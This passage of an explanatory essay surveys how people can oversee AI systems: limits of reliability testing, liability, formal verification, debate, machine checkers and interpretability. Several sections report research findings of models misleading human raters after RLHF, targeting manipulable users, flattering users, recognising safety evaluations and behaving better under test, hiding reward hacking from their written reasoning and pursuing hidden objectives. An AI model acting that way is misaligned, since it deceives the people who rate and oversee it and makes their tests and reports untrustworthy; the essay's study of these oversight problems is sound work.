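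Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails. HMRC's first rollout had 23,794 enquiries, so even if every one had been correct, the record would have supported only a claim that the error rate was below about 1 in 7,900. Ruling out a bad system takes far fewer runs, because a system that is wrong half the time has less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten cases right in a row.

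The 95% figure is also easy to misread. It means that a system failing at exactly rate p would pass only 5% of the time, but it doesn't account for how many systems were tested. If twenty developers each test such a system, on average one will get a clean run and can advertise it.

Testing is impractical for the failures that people fear most. A common target in civil aviation is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Applied to hours instead of runs, the rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*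 that if testers start with no other knowledge of a program and it runs for a thousand hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of surviving the next thousand.

Engineers who back up a machine with a second safeguard can multiply the two failure rates only if the backup is no worse on the cases that defeat the machine. Under that condition, a machine that fails once in 10,000 cases and a backup that misses one failure in ten would together fail once in 100,000. Butler and Finelli showed that experiments cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. The same applies to a human reviewer, who may well struggle with the same cases as the machine. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support human review either, and neither its advocates nor those of testing can prove extreme safety by counting failures.

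### When the record stops applying

The 3/p rule assumes that future cases will resemble the cases tested. HMRC's pilot was a poor guide to errors in the rollout because the agency widened the search and postponed the payroll check after the pilot. People who want to cause a failure violate the assumption more severely, because they search for a rare input that causes one and use it repeatedly.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers update AI models often, and strictly speaking, each update resets the count of clean runs to zero. Nobody will repeat 30,000 trials after every small change, so somebody has to judge which changes matter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies be legally required to go through a new official process when an update in effect amends the rule the system applies.

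Finally, the system must behave in use as it does under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. The cars would have kept passing more tests of the same kind. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model trained to score well could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, if the wording of test questions distinguishes them from questions in ordinary use.

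### Making someone pay

Liability could cover some of the failures that tests miss. A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for rare failures, and a court doesn't need to understand the model to make the developer pay. Crootof and colleagues list liability among the alternatives to a human in the loop, along with audits, performance standards and a right to contest decisions.

Liability works best when victims know that they have been harmed and can trace the harm to someone with money. The MIDAS case in Michigan met those conditions, because people knew that the state had taken their wages. They brought a class action, and the settlement committed the state to involving a person in every fraud determination, so in this case liability led back to human review.

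A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Even when the victims are obvious, courts may hold the wrong party liable. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to the human in the loop. This fits what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

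Liability is also weakest for the rare disasters that testing cannot rule out. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once a possible accident would bankrupt it, liability gives it no more reason to be careful if the accident would be ten times worse. Compulsory insurance raises that limit, but the insurer then has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and the 3/p rule applies to that estimate too.

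### Who judges the tests?

Somebody has to know the right answers to count failures. The auditors could determine that 93% of the MIDAS accusations were wrong only because people could establish which claimants had committed fraud. Testing therefore still needs people who can verify individual outputs, although they can work on a sample and take their time. Nobody can yet count the failures among outputs that no person can verify, such as a forecast for the next fifty years.

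Somebody must also validate the tests by deciding what counts as a failure and whether the test cases resemble real use, which a pass rate cannot settle. Caputo would have courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. Judges would then not have to study each model, but someone else would have to write the standards and notice when they are out of date. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* adds that someone must have the power to suspend a system. Whether public bodies have the access and authority to do this to AI developers is a separate question.

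Testing still relies on human checking, but people check the tests rather than each decision, which is more manageable. A few dozen specialists can examine the tests of a system that makes a million decisions, whereas nobody could read all of those decisions carefully. However, a mistake by the specialists affects every decision at once. They also need to be independent of the developer and able to recognise a weak test.

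Drug approval, London's model for AI, has always depended on such people. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the company's safety evidence was poor. She had no theory of how the drug might harm a fetus, but she kept asking for more evidence until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

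## The case for machines that check machines

Judging a piece of work often takes less ability than producing it. Frances Kelsey, for example, could see that the evidence for thalidomide was poor, though she could not have invented a drug herself. If the same is true of work done by AI systems, people could oversee machines that outperform them and hand much of the checking to other machines.

Finding the factors of a large number can be much harder than checking them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in New York during which, according to E. T. Bell, he never spoke. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on another, and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 both times. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon, without trusting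 Cole or knowing how he found them.

Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution can be harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

### Where checking is no easier

It is easy to measure the length of a delivery route but hard to show that no shorter route exists. Similarly, one successful break-in proves that a program has a security hole, but no single demonstration proves that it has none. Most safety claims are claims that something bad will never happen, so they are easier to refute than to confirm.

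Some outputs are hard to judge because their value depends on everything that follows. A novice cannot tell whether a Go move by DeepMind's AlphaZero is good, for example. Other outputs are hard to judge because an error could be anywhere. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so a checker has to read the contract about as carefully as the person who drafted it. Even a clever checker cannot verify a claim without the relevant facts, such as how a tossed coin landed under somebody else's hand.

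Researchers have tried two ways to make hard-to-check outputs easy to check. One is to have the machine prove that its output meets a specification. The other, scalable oversight, uses AI to break a hard judgement into parts that people can judge.

### Proof against a specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

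An AI may search for a proof for weeks, but a program of a few hundred lines, written by people, can check the result. As long as people can trust that program, they don't need to understand the AI system or even read the proof, so the system's opacity would matter much less. A proof is also harder to cheat than a test. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published by the British research agency that funds this work, makes that point about models that learn to pass tests without doing what the tests were meant to check.

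But people still have to get the other two parts right. In Park's example of the supply convoy, the map was the world model, and the proof was useless once the bridge had gone. Dalrymple and his co-authors concede much of this. They note that engineers routinely write specifications for things like collision avoidance, but ask how anyone would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure of harm may work until a capable system optimises for it, and then stop matching actual harm.

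They also give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps supports at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the system will behave safely in reality. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is only about 37%, even if the proof is perfect.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks the scheme doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He was especially scathing about an earlier proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He thought this would need something like a thousand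 years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a weaker requirement, that a synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is far easier to specify, but it doesn't protect against pathogens nobody has listed.

Andrew Dickson makes a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that proofs about the Perseverance Mars lander's software covered the program's internal design and did not show whether the craft would land safely. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter, answers that a world model need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still be true, and engineers can use it in proofs. If readings from the real system don't match the model, a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup.

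This is a good answer for a machine with a few measurable quantities and a safe state to fall back on. It is weaker elsewhere, because fewer plans can be proved safe under a more cautious model. A model that allows for anything a crowd might do is certain to be accurate, but almost no plan can be proved safe under it.

Learning the world model from data does not avoid the difficulty. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that a model's accuracy at prediction is not enough to infer its safety, since errors in its observations or memory can carry through into decisions. Nor can people simply hand the writing of specifications to a language model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether they meant the right thing remained unresolved. (Mathematicians have the same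 trouble with Lean code that does not match the paper it is supposed to formalise.)

The British programme has narrowed its aims. When it began in 2024, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a specification. Ammann (2026) says in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proving properties of software, hardware and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. Verified software already exists, and the environment it runs in is simple enough to describe. Ammann expects that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with particular care.

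### Checking decisions instead of code

Most software has no complete specification, and most teams will never write one. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) proposes a less demanding approach for teams whose AI agents write code faster than anyone can read it. People would approve the recorded decisions and contracts that the code must obey, such as which unit of time two services use when they exchange data. Automatic checks would then compare every change with those records.

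Gholinejad supports this with a simple model of review. Agents make r changes a day, and each change relies on k pieces of project knowledge, any of which has a probability s of being out of date. People can review c changes a day and catch a proportion d of the changes that rest on outdated knowledge. When r is greater than c, the number that get past them each day is

[1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (r − cd)

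Gholinejad's illustrative values are 5% for s, 5 for k and 80% for d. With these values and a team that can review 100 changes a day, if agents make 100 changes a day, about 23 rest on something outdated and fewer than 5 of those get through. If the agents make 1,000, the team can still review only 100, so about 208 affected changes get through and the reviewers catch only 8%. Better agents do not help, because they rely on the same outdated records. The model counts exposure to error rather than errors, because a change that rests on something outdated can still be correct.

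Some evidence suggests that the records go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 popular code repositories on GitHub and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the code, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how one reads a reference.

The remedy is untested. Gholinejad reports no measured effect for the tool that implements it and admits that the tool was developed without using its own decision records. In the current version, the agent itself compares changes with the records. People have less to read, but they still rely on a machine to check that the code complies with the records.

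### Debate

An agent's word is worth more if a rival has an incentive to contradict it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in this way:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most that was true and useful.
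4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the answer, so the judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination.

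Counting primes shows why this might work on problems far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500. If she gives the right figure, 95, she commits herself to 75 in the upper half, where there are 73. Bob points to the upper half, she has to split that count too, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. For primes up to a trillion, this takes about forty rounds.

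Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge only checks one proposed answer, it can settle the problems in NP. If one debater, Alice, makes a statement and the other, Bob, may reply, Alice needs a statement that wins the judge's decision whatever Bob says. With enough further rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

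The proof assumes debaters who play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and a judge who always answers the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy. The method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle. They worry in particular that people may believe what they already want to believe.

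"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which a neural network, acting as the judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and few arguments about policy come with evidence that reliable.

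### Repairing the theory

After experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes reported a serious problem in 2020 that became known as "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the flaw, even when both know there is one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is, so a person might read only a handful of sentences from an enormous contract. The method works only if the debaters can write out their whole reasoning in steps that a patient human could, in principle, have checked, which excludes answers that a model reaches by something more like intuition.

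*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that requirement. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each one. The prover then challenges one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the two systems debate it. The prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it, because the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout the argument and the prover cannot show which of them is wrong.

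The method also rejects some good arguments. It works only if a claim has at least one "stable" argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Without one, the method rejects the correct answer along with the false ones. In governance, rejecting a true claim is usually better than accepting a false one, but it can still do harm, as when an agency rejects a true flood warning.

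The first version of this paper also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found the error, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. Even specialists who prove theorems about how to check arguments can miss errors in their own proofs.

In both schemes, people judge debates during training, and their judgments set the standard the models learn. Once a doubly-efficient debater is in use, nobody consults a human judge, and its answer stands unless the opposing model objects. People can then refuse a particular output only if someone adds a step that lets them.

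### People as judges

The first trials with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges written arguments for two answers to a question, followed by rebuttals, and found that these did not help the judges answer correctly. Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges between human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges who had not read the story they were asked about were right 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% when they talked to a single expert who might be lying.

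*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The models could read the story and quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the theory predicts if the truth is easier to defend.

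These judges were people who lacked a document, but the main worry is about people who have all the documents and cannot follow the argument. A verified quotation helps them much less. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with machine judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task they tried, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone mainly where the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen.

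Two studies from 2025 used judges who already had beliefs of their own. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess factual claims about Covid-19. Those who heard two AI systems argue were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one. People who already held mainstream views benefited most. Sceptics moved less, but they did move towards the truth, which is partly reassuring about Irving's worry over belief.

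In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia and colleagues tested simple ways of helping people spot an AI system's mistakes, after telling them that the system was usually but not always right. None of the methods had an overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong, but people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was false. The team also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that these were probably due partly to human judges knowing things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

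Recchia and colleagues sensibly suggest testing whether any such method gives better results than simply accepting the machine's answer. If a model is right 95% of the time and assisted judges are right 88% of the time, the judges make the results worse unless their errors are much less serious or they know when to defer.

### Training a machine to satisfy its checker

A machine that learns from its checker's verdicts may learn to produce better work, or work that only looks better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that their models did the latter. They trained the models on reading questions and programming problems using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. They used stand-ins for human approval as the reward, then gave people between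 three and ten minutes to judge each answer.

The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try, though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. People would have caught more errors without the time limit, but real reviewers often have less than ten minutes.

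Later findings support this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so a sample of ordinary conversations would have looked fine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and OpenAI released it.

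Developers can also train models to produce outputs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people judging them under time limits made nearly twice as many errors. The researchers then trained a strong "prover" against a much weaker "verifier". The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in some rounds and incorrect ones in others, while the verifier learned to tell them apart.

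The honest solutions also became easier for people to check, although no person had taken part in the training. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. A developer who wants checkable answers therefore has to accept a less accurate model, which a competitor may be unwilling to do. The method also needs problems with known answers, so that training can correct the verifier when it is fooled. Such answers are available in school mathematics but not in economic policy.

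*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker overseer can succeed against a stronger system by having language models of different abilities play oversight games against each other. The paper measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. When the overseer was 400 points weaker, the fitted curves put its chance of success at 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game where players must identify a liar), 10.0% in finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fell further against still stronger systems.

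Those figures come from games between models, and a regulator could use more than one method. Still, a 50% chance of catching a dangerous system is poor protection. The results support working in small steps, in which people oversee a slightly stronger system that then helps them oversee the next, but an early error carries through to every later step.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second model can miss an error for the same reason the first made it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI checking AI has no outside standard of truth, so an error that training puts into a model turns up in every sample. They cite studies in which models asked to correct their own reasoning often made it worse. Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when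 two models both got a question wrong on one large test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

Defenders of machine checking can reply that a model trained to check outputs need not miss the same errors as the model that produced them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and trained a related model to find them. The model caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported some that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many real bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

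That reply works because running the code can show that a bug is real. A copy of AlphaZero can likewise check AlphaZero, since the rules of Go determine who won. Shared errors do little damage when the final check is something other than a trained model, such as a proof checker, a measurement or the text of a quoted document. Without such a check, two systems can agree on something false and neither will point it out. Language models trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have agreed that stress causes stomach ulcers, and a debater who blamed bacteria would probably have lost.

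### Verification as the scarce input

Each of these methods saves human effort but still depends on some that is hard to replace, such as writing the specification, approving the decisions or judging the last step of a debate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this remaining effort. In this theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens.

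When one input becomes cheap, value moves to whatever remains scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect people and firms to earn less from producing work and more from establishing what is true, recording where things came from and accepting liability for results. They also expect fewer people to be able to verify work, because junior staff learn to judge it by doing the kind of work that machines now take over.

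This is a theoretical model, and its main assumption does not hold everywhere. Checking a formal proof takes almost no effort, and making proofs easier to produce could make much software easier to verify. The assumption seems sound where someone has to decide whether a specification matches what people meant. Ammann's account of software fits the assumption. She writes that agents can produce more in an hour than human teams once did in months, while the ability to verify that work has lagged behind.

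The theory also predicts that firms will knowingly use work nobody has verified, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Unless liability corrects this, a company that checks all its code will release later than a rival that checks a tenth of its own, and customers may notice no difference until something breaks.

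## How opacity limits oversight

Checking a machine's work would often be easier if people could see how the machine did it. With many AI systems they can't, and the reasons vary. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three: owners may hide how a system works, people may lack the training to understand it, or machine learning may produce calculations that do not fit the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls the last "cognitive mismatch". The term covers two problems that need different remedies. Researchers may lack the tools to read a mechanism, or they may be able to read every step and still find the whole too complex to follow.

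### Four sources of opacity and their remedies

COMPAS, the program that scored Loomis's risk of reoffending, is opaque because its developer keeps the method secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. The remedy for secrecy is to compel disclosure, at least to auditors. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) notes that companies and governments both have an interest in resisting such disclosure.

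A public body can also avoid scrutiny by choosing a system that is hard to explain. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that officials control how opaque their algorithms are, and that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. It also argues that officials can often disclose something useful even about a model nobody can explain. On this view, nobody should take an agency's word that its system is too complex to account for.

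Disclosing information does little for people who cannot understand it. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends addressing this lack of expertise through better education and independent experts who advise the people affected. Institutions can also run short of expertise. By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. According to Rost, its staff could review any one of them but struggle to keep up with them all. They can prioritise some, but the rest stay unreviewed.

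The developer of a large neural network may have full access to it and plenty of experts and still not know why it produced an output. The network is a long list of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. One remedy is interpretability research, which tries to work out from those numbers what a network is computing. Another is to use a simpler model that people can read, though it may be less accurate. A court could use such a model to score defendants, but no readable model can write software or legal briefs.

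Some processes are too complex for a person to follow in full even when every step is visible. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "essentially" opaque to people if their nature prevents them from knowing all its relevant steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, discusses this definition using a Met Office climate model. A person could check any single addition in such a model by hand, but not all of them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point about the connections in a neural network.

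Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles which steps are relevant. A climate scientist can know the main stages of a calculation and hardly needs to know each addition. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. Understanding then depends on whether somebody can find a description of the process that is short enough to follow and still accurate. Rost calls reasoning with no such description incomprehensible rather than merely opaque. Nobody has produced such a description for today's models or shown that none exists. If none exists, disclosure will not help, and people must either verify the output some other way or refuse to rely on it.

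### Reading a small network

The toy network that Park uses as evidence shows what reading a mechanism involves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have acquired a general method.

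The method has four steps:

1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.
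4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 20 leaves a remainder of 7. If the network used only the frequency k = 1, the answer 7 would score 1 and the answer 8 would score 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could produce the wrong result. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

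None of this is visible in the raw numbers. The researchers found it by using a Fourier transform to rewrite the numbers as sums of waves. In that form, the part of the network that represents the inputs used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons in one layer, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. The researchers then tested their explanation by interfering with the network. It performed much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, and better when they removed everything else.

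Researchers who knew no Fourier analysis would have had no reason to try the transform. Even those who knew it kept disagreeing about how networks do modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that very similar networks often use another method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still working out how a trained network turns the waves into an answer, and why training produces them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has fewer than 250,000 parameters, and its task was one they already knew how to do.

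### Reading a large one

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. Researchers have since built some. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrived at particular outputs. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal components estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit. But the researchers found a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

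In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied a single skill in more depth: how the same model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires counting characters. They found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve and twists that curve to estimate how much room is left. They understood this mechanism well enough to write text that made the model miscount. As with modular addition, recognizing the mechanism required knowledge of the relevant geometry. Their account covers only line breaks, so it would not help anyone find out why a model had recommended refusing a loan.

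Access to a model's internals can help investigators find a problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that rated its answers. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only put questions to the model. This is good evidence for giving auditors access, but the researchers had planted the problem for the teams to find. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they cannot tell whether they missed something.

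Interpretability cannot yet certify that a model has no hidden goal, because that would require a nearly complete account of the model. Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several but will not provide high confidence by itself. Later that year, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems where a partial understanding is useful. In July 2026, Park still described what the tools reveal as "fragments".

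Such a certificate would be most valuable where tests are least reliable. Rost reports that frontier models can detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. He argues that disclosure does not solve this, because an evaluator with all of a model's weights may still be unable to determine how it will behave in use. Researchers have made some progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes researchers suppressing internal signals associated with the model recognising a test. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some cases, so its ordinary test results had slightly overstated how well it behaves. However, researchers can only suppress the signals they have identified.

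### Stated reasoning as evidence

What a model writes about its reasoning may not match what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, not the method they had traced. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may be inaccurate too, even though reading it looks like a much easier way to learn why they gave an answer.

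Chen, Benton and colleagues tested written reasoning more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not a good reason for a reviewer to feel reassured.

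The team also trained models in settings where they could score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Written reasoning can still be useful to reviewers despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a complicated task that way. Emmons and colleagues studied complicated tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that the written reasoning usually exposed what the model was doing. Reviewers can therefore learn more from it about an elaborate plan than about a simple bias. They learn something important if the reasoning mentions the professor, but a page of sensible chemistry doesn't rule out that the professor's opinion decided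 the answer. Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who has to decide whether to accept an output. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong, such as for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted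 them.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) reports that the advice improved people's accuracy, but that explaining it worked no better than showing how confident the system was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

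In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the correct exit from a maze and showed them an AI system's answer, in some cases with its route highlighted. In difficult mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a highlighted route takes much less work than solving the maze.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for this pattern by arguing that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. Describing how the system reached the answer is not enough. A route through a maze lets people verify the answer, but a chart showing that income made up 30% of a credit score does not, because income could make up 30% of a good score or a bad one. Fok and Weld add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation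 comes with the answer.

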